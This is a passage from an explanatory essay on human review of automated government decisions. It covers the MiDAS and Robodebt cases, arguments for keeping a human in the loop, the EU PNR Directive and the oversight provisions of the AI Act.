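Neither percentage means that the claimants had received the right amount. In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, and MiDAS had no way of establishing intent.

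The cases that investigators received may have been stronger to begin with, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure what the investigators contributed. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account, the agency attributed 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to one shortcut. It had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. This made people appear to have worked in weeks when they had not, and an investigator who applied the method faithfully would have confirmed the mistake.

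Michigan settled one federal lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collection and review the findings, and its legislature later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. In Bauserman's case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages. The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). According to Carr, about 3,000 people are sharing the money. The agency accepts that it wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard.

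Cahoo's lawsuit went less well. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), a federal appeals court accepted that *Goldberg* would clearly forbid cutting off current benefits by computer without notice and a hearing. But the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped claiming benefits, and each had received notices and a right to appeal months or years before the state took any money. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate. It held that no earlier ruling had made it clear to the two supervisors still being sued that such notices were inadequate.

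A chance to be heard before the loss offers little protection if silence counts as an admission. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of Michigan's cases, about 7%. Suspending decisions during an appeal, even if done without fail, would not have helped people in the other 93%. They needed a rule that an unanswered questionnaire does not change a case until a person has found evidence of fraud.

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged a person's annual income from tax records over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. Suppose a casual worker earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income while she claims benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

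The agency then asked her to explain the difference. If she did not, or could not find payslips from years earlier, it decided that she owed a debt. It could recover the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. According to the Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt, compliance officers had previously examined the file and used their legal powers to ask employers for information. The scheme moved that work to the recipient, who had no such powers.

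The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government eventually reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, so there is no reversal rate to compare with Michigan's. The Commission reported in 2023 that averaging broke social security law and often gave inaccurate results. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share, according to The New Daily (2026).

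Outside checks existed throughout. A tribunal rejected averaging in many individual appeals, but the government kept using it for everyone else. The national Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015.

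According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued soon after *Goldberg* that individual hearings were not enough and that agencies also needed a quality assurance system to find and correct their errors. Australia's appeals show why, since each successful appeal cancelled one debt but left the default in place for the next person.

### The cost of waiting

Pausing outputs is expensive, as the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *Goldberg*. The Court expected that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people before their hearings, but thought that prompt hearings and better use of staff could keep the cost down. It also counted correct payment as an interest of the state, since the state pays welfare so that eligible people can live.

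Skipping the check can be expensive too. Michigan had to refund more than $20.8 million before it paid the $20 million settlement. The New Daily reports that Robodebt cost the Australian government over A$2.4 billion. That total seems to include A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts that were never owed, so it probably overstates the cost. The two class action settlements still came to about A$660 million, on top of repaying what the government had collected. But these are two of the worst cases on record, and they do not prove that checking first is always cheaper.

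The more serious objection is that delay can also violate rights. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities must respond immediately to allegations of domestic violence. A court that left every protective order in a queue until a reviewer was free could fail in that duty. The man's right to a hearing does not require such a delay. A judge on call can make a short-term order on the woman's evidence and hear him within days, which limits how long he is restricted without leaving her to bear all the risk.

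The objection is a good reason not to pause every decision, but a fail-safe can treat different outputs from the same system differently. Someone applying for a benefit gets no money while the decision is paused, so a rule that protects existing claimants can harm new ones. An agency could let software approve straightforward applications immediately and hold only the refusals for a person to review, with a provisional payment if the wait grows long. The agency would pay some people by mistake, but it can estimate and cap that cost.

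A shortage of reviewers remains a problem, because someone still has to decide each paused case, and managers are tempted to drop the check as the queue grows. They can slow the system down instead. HMRC could have opened fewer enquiries each week and checked payroll records first, although it would then have paid some families abroad for a little longer.

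## Why the law wants a person there

Lawmakers who insist on a human reviewer have several reasons, and only some of them concern mistakes. They insist on one even though people are slow and expensive reviewers, and an agency could clear its queue by using better software instead.

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Huq (2020) uses the story to show what people fear about decisions by machines, but argues that these fears do not justify a general right to have a person decide. Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

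Taylor could have valued that person's help because it corrected a mistake, or because it meant that somebody had looked at her case. She may also have wanted someone to listen to her, to see her as more than a record, or to take responsibility for the result. Each of these reasons supports a separate argument for human involvement, so an objection that defeats one argument may not defeat the others.

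### Catching what the machine misses

The need to correct errors is the most direct argument for a human fail-safe. *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard* (Amoroso, 2026) describes human involvement as a "fail-safe mechanism" that prevents AI systems from producing outcomes that unlawfully interfere with human rights. People also make mistakes, as Amoroso accepts, but AI systems make different ones. A system may misread the context, invent information, or give a wildly wrong answer because somebody has slightly altered the input. Amoroso attributes these errors to a "semantic gap", in which the system finds statistical patterns without understanding them. A person who does understand them may notice when a result makes no sense.

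The argument for human review requires that the reviewer notice a useful share of the system's mistakes and not add too many of her own. She will not notice enough of them if she uses the same faulty method as the system, as Michigan's investigators did when they spread people's wages evenly over a quarter. The argument does not depend on whether the newest AI models understand anything, which is disputed.

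Huq disputes the second claim in *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay for the magazine Psyche. He cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared clinicians' judgment with simple statistical tools. According to Huq, this research shows that adding human review even to a simple tool tends to produce more mistakes. Something similar happened in Flint, Michigan, in 2018, when the city gave in to pressure from residents and dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over had a far lower hit rate.

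A rough inequality shows when this objection succeeds. Let *r* be the share of outputs that are wrongful, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of sound outputs that she wrongly stops. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if *r* × *c* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *w*. (The *Mathews* factors include the errors a check would catch but not the ones it would add.) If the reviewer catches half of the wrongful outputs, she has less room for error when the system is more accurate. When 59% of outputs are wrongful, as with HMRC's matches, she could wrongly stop up to 72% of the sound ones before she added more mistakes than she removed. When only 2% are wrongful, that limit falls to about 1% of the sound ones.

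The objection is weaker against a fail-safe than against human review in general. The inequality gives all mistakes equal weight, but a needless stop at a well-designed gate usually causes a short delay, while missing a wrongful output may leave a family without its income. Meehl's comparison was also about the accuracy of predictions. A more accurate system would still have flagged Ms Čakarević, because the bureau had its facts right and the demand for repayment was wrongful anyway.

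Huq proposes improving the machine instead. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it rates at 30% risk turn out to have the problem. Huq's proposed right goes further, covering due process, privacy and equality. Auditors or an ombudsman would enforce it by examining how often the system is wrong, who bears the errors, and whether its designers could have done better with the technology available. Such an audit could expose an error rate as high as MiDAS's without anyone having to appeal. But a well-calibrated system is still wrong about some people, and an audit of past decisions comes too late for them, so an agency has reason to want both an audit and a fail-safe.

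Crootof and colleagues question the assumption that a person's strengths will make up for a machine's weaknesses. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers have used to divide up work. A lawmaker sees that software is inflexible and adds a person, because people are flexible. But the software's speed may leave that person no time to use judgment, and the person's biases may undo the software's consistency. When two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found that the automated flight-control system had a design flaw and that training materials told pilots too little about the system, so the pilots were poorly prepared to guard against its failures.

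Crootof and colleagues disagree among themselves about how much to trust machines, but they do not conclude that people should be left out. They recommend that lawmakers regulate the person and the machine together, including the training and the displays. If they are right, the argument from correction needs separate evidence for each system, and that evidence can be hard to interpret. They present MiDAS as a cautionary tale about leaving people out, because the error rate was lower when staff were involved, but Huq points out that even then its accuracy was not much better than a coin flip.

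### Looking at the particular case

No general rule can list in advance every circumstance that affects whether a measure is proportionate. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. This assumption is reasonable for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who objects to transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient would discount the program's figure.

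Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, describe a teacher whose student keeps failing. The teacher talks to the student, finds out about a learning disability or siblings who need care at home, and extends the deadlines. The marks were accurate, but the conversation changed what the school ought to do about them.

This argument starts from the legal premise that the authorities must consider the individual. No experiment could refute that, but the argument also relies on factual premises. One is that the system lacks the relevant information, though an agency can sometimes fix that by adding a question to a form or letting software read the whole file. Another is that an official will look for the missing facts and weigh them sensibly. But an official with two hundred files to clear in a day will probably sort them by rules of thumb, which also means treating people as members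 of a group.

Huq finds the line between human and machine decisions less sharp than it first appears, and so rejects the lack of individual attention as a general reason for a right to a human decision. Huq accepts, however, that machines should not make decisions that involve morally charged judgments, or decisions for which there is nothing suitable to predict. A program could estimate how likely Ms Čakarević was to repay €2,600, but whether the state should make a sick woman with no significant income pay for its own mistake is a moral question. Similar questions come up whenever proportionality is in doubt, so Huq's exception may cover many of the decisions for which lawmakers want a fail-safe.

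Individual attention can also make treatment less equal. Crootof and colleagues note that if reviewers treat every case as an exception, people in the same position get different results, even though equal treatment was one of the reasons for using an automated system.

### Being heard

Someone who loses a benefit after a fair hearing has still been able to tell her side to a person who could have decided otherwise. She has also learned the reasons for the decision, so she can judge whether to accept or challenge it. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, argues that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of automated outputs but can provide the "ear" that affected people are entitled to.

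People are entitled to a hearing regardless of how many errors it uncovers. A hearing requires an official who is able and willing to change the result, so whether a particular official provides one is a question of fact. Crootof and colleagues mention the clerk at a vehicle licensing office who can only reply "that's all the computer will let me do". Although the clerk listens to the complaint, the person complaining has not had a hearing, because the clerk cannot change the result.

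A powerless official may still make a decision more acceptable to the people it affects. Crootof and colleagues cite research by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though they cared far more about how the data had been gathered. An organisation could exploit this by having a friendly official present a result they do not understand and cannot change.

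Huq's main objection to hearings is that some people are more likely than others to use them. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated grades for 175,000 students, partly from past data. The UK did something similar for A-levels, the exams used for university entrance. Suppose such a formula gives 100 students grades that are too low, half of them from rich families and half from poor ones. If 60% of the rich students and 20% of the poor ones appeal, and every appeal succeeds, 40 of the errors disappear. Poor students have 40 of the 60 remaining errors, so their share rises from half to two thirds. Appeals can therefore make a system more accurate but less fair. Students are also unlikely to appeal against grades that are too high, so any undeserved advantage the formula gave to richer schools remains.

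This is a strong objection to relying on appeals, and the history of Robodebt supports it. It is weaker against a hearing that officials offer everyone before acting, and it does not apply to a gate, where a reviewer checks every case without being asked. Huq's auditors could correct the formula for all the students, including those who would never appeal. But they would not listen to any individual student, so an audit cannot replace a hearing for people entitled to one.

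### More than a record

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty's first principle is human dignity. Its *Explanatory Report* (2024) states that the use of AI should not dehumanise people or "reduce them to mere data points".

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of the argument from dignity. In the weak version, the person protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering individual circumstances or letting people contest the result, so this version relies on the same factual premises as the arguments already described. In the strong version, a decision is more humane simply because a person took part in it. Its premise is that letting a machine make an important decision about someone is disrespectful even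 if the machine is right, so evidence about error rates could not refute it.

The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". If a human decision-maker were enough, a clerk who approved a thousand files without opening them would have respected the dignity of a thousand people, which is hard to believe. Defenders of the strong version can reasonably answer that respect requires attention, which the clerk did not give. But then someone has to find out whether officials actually give cases their attention.

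Dignity may also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a machine would wrongly send 5 defendants in 100 to prison and a judge would wrongly send 8. Insisting on the judge would then wrongly imprison three more people in every 100, which would also seriously injure their dignity. Crootof and colleagues think it may be right to keep a central role for judges in sentencing even if an algorithm could predict reoffending more accurately. They also accept that protecting dignity in one way can damage it in another. Measuring how many extra mistakes the judge would make doesn't settle how many are worth accepting.

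### Someone to answer for the decision

Software cannot pay compensation or lose its job. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the law holds people liable partly to repair the victim's loss and partly to deter wrongdoing. They add that AI systems cannot be liable because they have no legal personality. If a trained doctor confirms each diagnosis an AI system suggests, a patient who receives the wrong treatment can hold someone responsible.

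Few people would dispute that somebody should answer for a decision that harms someone, but that need not be the reviewer. The Council of Europe asks for clear lines of responsibility leading back to "specific individuals or entities", and an entity can be a whole agency or company. The state of Michigan, for example, paid the MiDAS settlement. Accountability is therefore a good reason to identify a responsible organisation, but a weaker reason to put a person into every decision.

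Putting a person in an automated system can even make accountability worse. The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they did not control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

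Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain switched it to manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer the steering without realising it. A notice on the screen showed which station was in control, but it was so small that neither helmsman noticed that the wrong station was steering. In August 2017 the ship collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide and agreed to spend almost $500 million on fitting its destroyers with a revised version of the system.

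In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein argues that human oversight in general "improperly responsibilises humans". Fink has a similar concern about civil servants who are formally accountable for decisions but lack the understanding or time to influence them. She describes this as setting them up for failure.

A fair arrangement would match blame to control. According to Crootof and colleagues, a person may legitimately be responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A benefits reviewer could then be responsible for her decision on a file she had time to read, while the agency would be responsible for the software, her workload and what happens when nobody checks. This meets Elish's objection in principle, but somebody has to establish how much control the reviewer really had.

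Accountability might also help a reviewer catch errors, if having to answer for her approvals makes her read more carefully. It could equally make her reluctant to override the system, because she would have to explain a mistaken override, whereas if she wrongly agreed with the system she could say that she followed its recommendation.

### Which roles can stop an output

Fink classifies the roles of the person in the loop as output-oriented, process-oriented or accountability-oriented. Correcting mistakes and judging individual cases both aim at a better output. Hearing people and respecting their dignity mainly concern the process, whatever the result. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and one person may have several at once. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions.

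| Role | What the person is there to do | Is it a fail-safe role? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt the result to the case, or counteract bias | Yes, if she can act before the output takes effect |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it malfunctions | Yes, if stopping or taking over leaves people safe |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Partly. A delay gives others time to notice a problem |
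| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | No. She can explain a result that she cannot change |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Not by itself |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Not by itself |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | No |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | No |
| Interface | Help people use the system or understand its results | No |

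Even a reviewer whose job is to correct errors is part of a fail-safe only if the case stays in a safe state when she is absent.

A person can be valuable without being a fail-safe. Suppose an official hears a claimant out, explains why she does not qualify, and correctly upholds the refusal. The official has caught no error, but the claimant has received the hearing that the law promised her. A person can also prevent errors without hearing from anyone affected. An analyst who notices that a batch of matches rests on faulty passenger data, and deletes the batch before any letters go out, protects hundreds of families who may never learn that they were at risk.

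The roles also require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs to understand how the system reached the result but does not need to be able to change it, and someone who is there only to take the blame needs no power at all. Crootof and colleagues therefore urge lawmakers to state which role they have in mind, since otherwise nobody can design the job properly or tell whether the person is doing it well. Stating the role would also expose some disguised motives. For instance, members of a profession who want to protect their jobs often argue that the public needs them to catch errors.

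Goldenfein sees the same confusion in research on human oversight. Researchers treat it as a single thing, although its function varies between organisations, and then struggle to show that it achieves any of its supposed goals.

### A rule about how to decide

The main attraction of human involvement as a procedural safeguard is that lawmakers can require a person to consider a case without first agreeing on what the right decision would be. A substantive rule would have to state in advance, for example, how much overpaid benefit a state may recover from someone who is ill and has no income. The clear twelve-month limit in Croatian law did not prevent the violation of Ms Čakarević's rights. A procedural rule leaves the decision to someone who has the file and can ask for missing information.

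This is particularly useful in a treaty. The signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention include Albania, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, which have very different laws on welfare, policing and immigration. The Council of Europe says the drafters deliberately kept the convention's principles general so that states could apply them flexibly. By mid-June 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which gives no date for the convention's entry into force.

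Article 15 of the convention requires states to ensure that "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" are available to people when an AI system significantly affects their enjoyment of human rights. Each state judges for itself whether an effect is significant. Human involvement appears only in the explanatory report, where the Council of Europe states that effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", including review by people before or after the decision.

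Earlier drafts of the treaty were stronger. Amoroso recounts that in 2021 the committee preparing it wanted a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions that an AI system had made or informed. The first draft, in June 2022, included a right to human review. The July 2023 draft omitted it, and by December only a passage in brackets recognised the "importance" of review. The final text dropped that too, although the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly had unanimously asked for a reference to human review. The negotiators met in private, so the reasons are uncertain, but according to some reports the United States opposed any binding language on the subject.

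The explanatory report does not fill the gap, because its drafters wrote "should" rather than "must" and stated that the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Amoroso concludes that it can help clarify Article 15's vague wording but cannot create a duty. The report also treats review before and after a decision as two forms of the same safeguard, although only review beforehand can keep a wrongful output from taking effect.

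The flexibility of a procedural rule is also its weakness, because an agency can follow the rule and still reach unlawful results. Lawmakers may find it easier to require human oversight than to decide whether the state should use a system at all. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop are currently there just to show that somebody has done something, and they cite the researcher Ben Green's argument that oversight rules often legitimise faulty algorithms. These concerns are a good reason for lawmakers to set substantive limits wherever they can agree on them, such as bans on the worst uses. They are a weaker argument against having procedural rules at all, because some questions depend on facts that nobody has until a particular case comes up.

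Amoroso argues that states have a duty to provide human oversight even though the treaty does not say so. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to take effective measures against foreseeable risks to people's rights, and has traditionally applied this rule to dangers such as hazardous industries. Amoroso reasons that AI systems can pose such a risk, that human involvement reduces it, and that technical safeguards alone cannot do the same job. The last two claims repeat the argument from correction, and both depend on evidence. If a state learned that its reviewers were missing most of the wrongful outputs, its duty would require it to improve the check, add other safeguards or stop using the system.

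## Laws that require a person to confirm or stop an output

A 2016 EU directive covers government screening of air passengers. If a computer picks out a passenger, a person must review the result before it can go to the police. The EU AI Act covers many more systems, but for most of them it requires only that somebody be able to step in. The Council of Europe's AI treaty mentions human oversight only in its explanatory report.

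### From a booking to a police decision

Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, with the itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), known as the PNR Directive, they send these records to a passenger information unit, a national office that belongs to the police or a similar authority. The directive covers every flight between the EU and the rest of the world, and member states can extend it to flights within the EU. A record can go through five steps:

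1. Software compares the record with databases, such as lists of wanted people, or with criteria that the unit has set beforehand.
2. If something fits, the software reports a positive match, also called a hit.
3. Under Article 6(5), a person must review each hit individually, "by non-automated means", to see whether the police need to act.
4. Under Article 6(6), the unit may send a passenger's data to the police only case by case, and only after this review.
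5. The police decide what to do. Under Article 7(6), they may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on the passenger, or significantly affects the passenger, "only by reason of the automated processing".

A hit stays with the unit unless someone reviews it, and the passenger travels as planned. This protects innocent passengers, but the unit has little time to find a dangerous one, because airlines send the records 24 to 48 hours before departure and again when boarding closes. A unit that shut at night could miss dangerous passengers, so it needs a rota, much like the child-protection office. When a reviewer rejects a hit, the unit may keep a note of it so that the software does not flag the same person by mistake next time.

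### Wrong five times out of six

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged Belgium's version of these rules in 2017. Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the matter to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which issued its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), usually called *Ligue des droits humains*.

The Court of Justice had already considered passenger data in Opinion 1/15 of July 2017, on an agreement between the EU and Canada. It held that automated analysis of this data always has some margin of error, because it relies on unverified data and on models and criteria fixed in advance. The Court added that how seriously the analysis interferes with people's rights depends mainly on those models and criteria, and on the databases used.

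In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that the software had wrongly identified at least five out of every six people it picked out. The Court took this figure from a review of the directive by the European Commission (2020), the EU's executive. The error rate is well above the 59% in HMRC's first Child Benefit rollout, but reviewers caught these errors, whereas HMRC's errors stopped people's payments.

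The figure is better evidence about the software than about the reviewers. A wrong hit that a reviewer approved would count as correct, so the software may have been wrong more often than the figure indicates. The figure also does not show how many dangerous passengers the reviewers wrongly cleared. It does suggest that they were not approving every hit.

A measure that limits rights must be suitable for its purpose to be proportionate. This software is mostly wrong about the people it flags and may miss others entirely, and the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that both kinds of error can limit the system's suitability. But it held that they did not make the system unsuitable for contributing to the fight against terrorism and serious crime, since the Commission reported that the system had already identified passengers who presented a risk. The Court added that suitability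 "essentially depends" on whether the human review works properly.

Some numbers make the first part of this answer easier to accept. Suppose a million passengers include 20 people whom the police want to find, and the software flags 60 passengers, ten of them correctly. Five out of six flags are wrong, and the software misses half the targets. But a flagged passenger is still more than 8,000 times as likely to be a target as one chosen at random. Software like this could be useful for deciding whose record to read, but it would be a terrible basis for an arrest. It is unclear whether the real screening performs anything like this, because the judgment does not give the number of dangerous passengers the screening found, and "contributing" to an aim is a low standard.

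Under the second part, the screening is lawful only if humans review its hits. If a country's reviewers approved every hit, at least five out of six people whose data reached the police would have been flagged by mistake, and the Court's argument that the screening is suitable would be very hard to apply there. The Court did not have to decide such a case, but it said that governments must give the units the staff and equipment they need for the review.

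A reviewer who rejects a hit, however good the review, cannot undo the first interference, which occurs when everybody's records are sent and analysed. The Court held that this seriously interferes with privacy and data protection, and described the directive as creating a surveillance regime that is "continuous, untargeted and systematic". It nevertheless upheld the directive, on a strict reading of its terms. The digital rights group EDRi titled its response *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*.

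### What the reviewer has to check

The directive gives little detail on how to review a hit, so the Court of Justice of the European Union added requirements. Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the units must set objective review criteria, partly so that different reviewers treat similar passengers alike. Reviewers must use these criteria to establish whether the passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing was discriminatory. The units must keep records of the reviews so that others can check them.

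The unit must not pass on a hit if the review finds nothing that could raise a reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to believe the result is discriminatory. The passenger therefore gets the benefit of the doubt, whereas MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

These criteria go beyond accuracy. The Court held that states may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel, and that they must ensure this "in particular" during the individual review. If the software correctly matches a passenger to an alert for shoplifting, the reviewer should still reject the match, because the directive does not allow this kind of screening for ordinary crime.

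The police must then do their own check. They must take the reviewer's conclusion into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's result. They must also ensure that both the automated processing and the review were lawful. Two checks should catch more mistakes than one, but a police officer who knows that a specialist has already approved the hit may not look very hard. Deferring to a colleague can let through the same mistakes as automation bias.

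### Criteria that people can understand

The passenger must be able to understand how the software, its criteria and the criteria for the human review work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. The police do not have to reveal the criteria themselves at this stage, which makes sense because a trafficker who knew them could book a different kind of trip. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs operate. The passenger must be able to do the same, except where state security is at risk.

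The Court also held that the units cannot use self-learning systems that can change their own assessment process, criteria or weightings without human intervention or review, because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria. It further reasoned that AI can be so opaque that nobody can tell why a program produced a hit, which could make the individual review pointless and deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court.

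These two reasons apply to slightly different systems. A neural network that engineers train once and then freeze does not change its own criteria, but its hits may be just as hard to explain. A simple points system that adjusts its own weights every week is easy to explain, but the ban covers it if nobody reviews the changes. The Court did not say how to treat the frozen network, but its concern about opacity suggests that a unit should use one only if a reviewer can find out enough about a hit to test it.

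Nearly three years later, the EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint statement, the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025).

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk AI systems. Most are for use in areas listed in Annex III, such as public benefits, hiring, policing and border control. Others are products, or safety components of products, such as medical devices. Software that only follows rules written by people generally does not count as AI under the Act, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

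The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs. In a hypothetical case that illustrates what they require, a benefits agency buys an AI system that reads claimants' files and recommends whose payments to stop.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. If a caseworker's screen shows a recommendation but gives her no way to change it, the provider has probably failed to meet this requirement. Paragraph 1 does not require the caseworker to look at every file.

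**Paragraph 2** requires oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that "persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Oversight therefore supplements a well-made system and does not excuse a bad one. The Machinery Regulation treats emergency stops in much the same way. Because the paragraph refers to rights and not just to errors, its purpose extends to accurate outputs that would be unlawful to act on, such as a demand like the one Ms Čakarević received.

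**Paragraph 3** requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the example, the provider could program the system to hold every recommendation to stop payments until a caseworker approves it, or put the same rule in the instructions. Either measure would create a gate, but paragraph 3 does not always require one before someone's benefits are stopped.

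**Paragraph 4** lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of trouble;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or halt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

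The first three abilities prepare a person to work at either a gate, where an output needs confirmation, or a switch, where it takes effect unless someone stops it. The last two are the powers a person needs at a switch. A caseworker at a gate also needs to be able to disregard an output, but the agency could give her that power without creating a gate. For example, the system might stop payments automatically at midnight unless she has overridden the recommendation. This arrangement could satisfy paragraph 4 if she has the training, the time and a working override button. But if she is ill that day, families would lose their income without anyone having looked at their files.

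The Act covers such different systems that requiring a person to confirm every output would suit some of them badly. A medical device that has to react within a second, for example, cannot wait for a signature. Lawmakers could have required confirmation for a limited set of outputs, such as those that take away a person's income, but they required it for only one kind, in paragraph 5.

Article 14 requires the stop function to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", a phrase that describes the system and not the people it affects. If an agency halts its system at noon, the software may be safe, with no files lost and no new recommendations, while 200 families whose payments it stopped that morning still have no money. Article 14 does not define "safe state" or specify what should happen to those families, so a stop button alone is not a fail-safe for them. An agency that wants the button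 to protect them has to decide in advance how a halt affects earlier decisions. For example, a halt could also suspend any decision from the same batch.

### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces on camera. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

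A second person helps less if they make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each wrongly approves 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both approve only 4%. If half of each person's mistakes involve lookalikes who would fool anyone, as Shaun Thompson and his brother might, and the rest are independent, both approve about 11%. An agency could lower that figure by giving the two people different evidence, such as another photograph.

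The two-person requirement has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to arrest or removal from the country. The exception may be reasonable for a border guard who works alone at night, but a colleague elsewhere could often compare the faces on a screen. It is also unclear whether one person must still confirm the match, since the text removes the requirement for "at least two" without specifying a replacement.

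### The deployer's duties

Only the deployer of a system can give someone the time and authority to use an override button supplied by the provider. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system. Separate rules apply to law enforcement.

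Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. An agency in HMRC's position, with most of its matches turning out to be wrong, could not simply have told its caseworkers to be more careful. But the duty begins only when the deployer has noticed the problem, which is one reason to count how often reviewers reject outputs.

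Article 26 gives the police further duties when they use biometric identification on recorded footage to search for a suspect or a convicted person. They may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based "solely" on the system's output, a word also used in Article 22 of the GDPR. They must request authorisation for each search, either beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The request goes to a judicial authority, or to an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data. Article 26 sets a deadline for the request but not for the answer, so it does not settle how long a search already under way can continue if the authority never replies.

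The table classifies these provisions by what happens to an output if nobody acts. The classification is inferred from their wording, because neither law uses the terms "gate" or "switch".

| Provision | If nobody acts | Type |
|---|---|---|
| PNR Directive, Article 6(5) and (6) | The hit stays with the passenger information unit | Gate |
| AI Act, Article 14(4), power to override | The output takes effect, unless the deployer has chosen to require approval | Switch |
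| AI Act, Article 14(4), stop function | The system keeps running | Switch |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Nobody may act on the identification | Gate, unless the exception applies |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | The system stays in use | Switch for the whole organisation |
| AI Act, Article 26(10), police decisions | The police may not rely on the output alone | Partly a gate, since other evidence may be enough |

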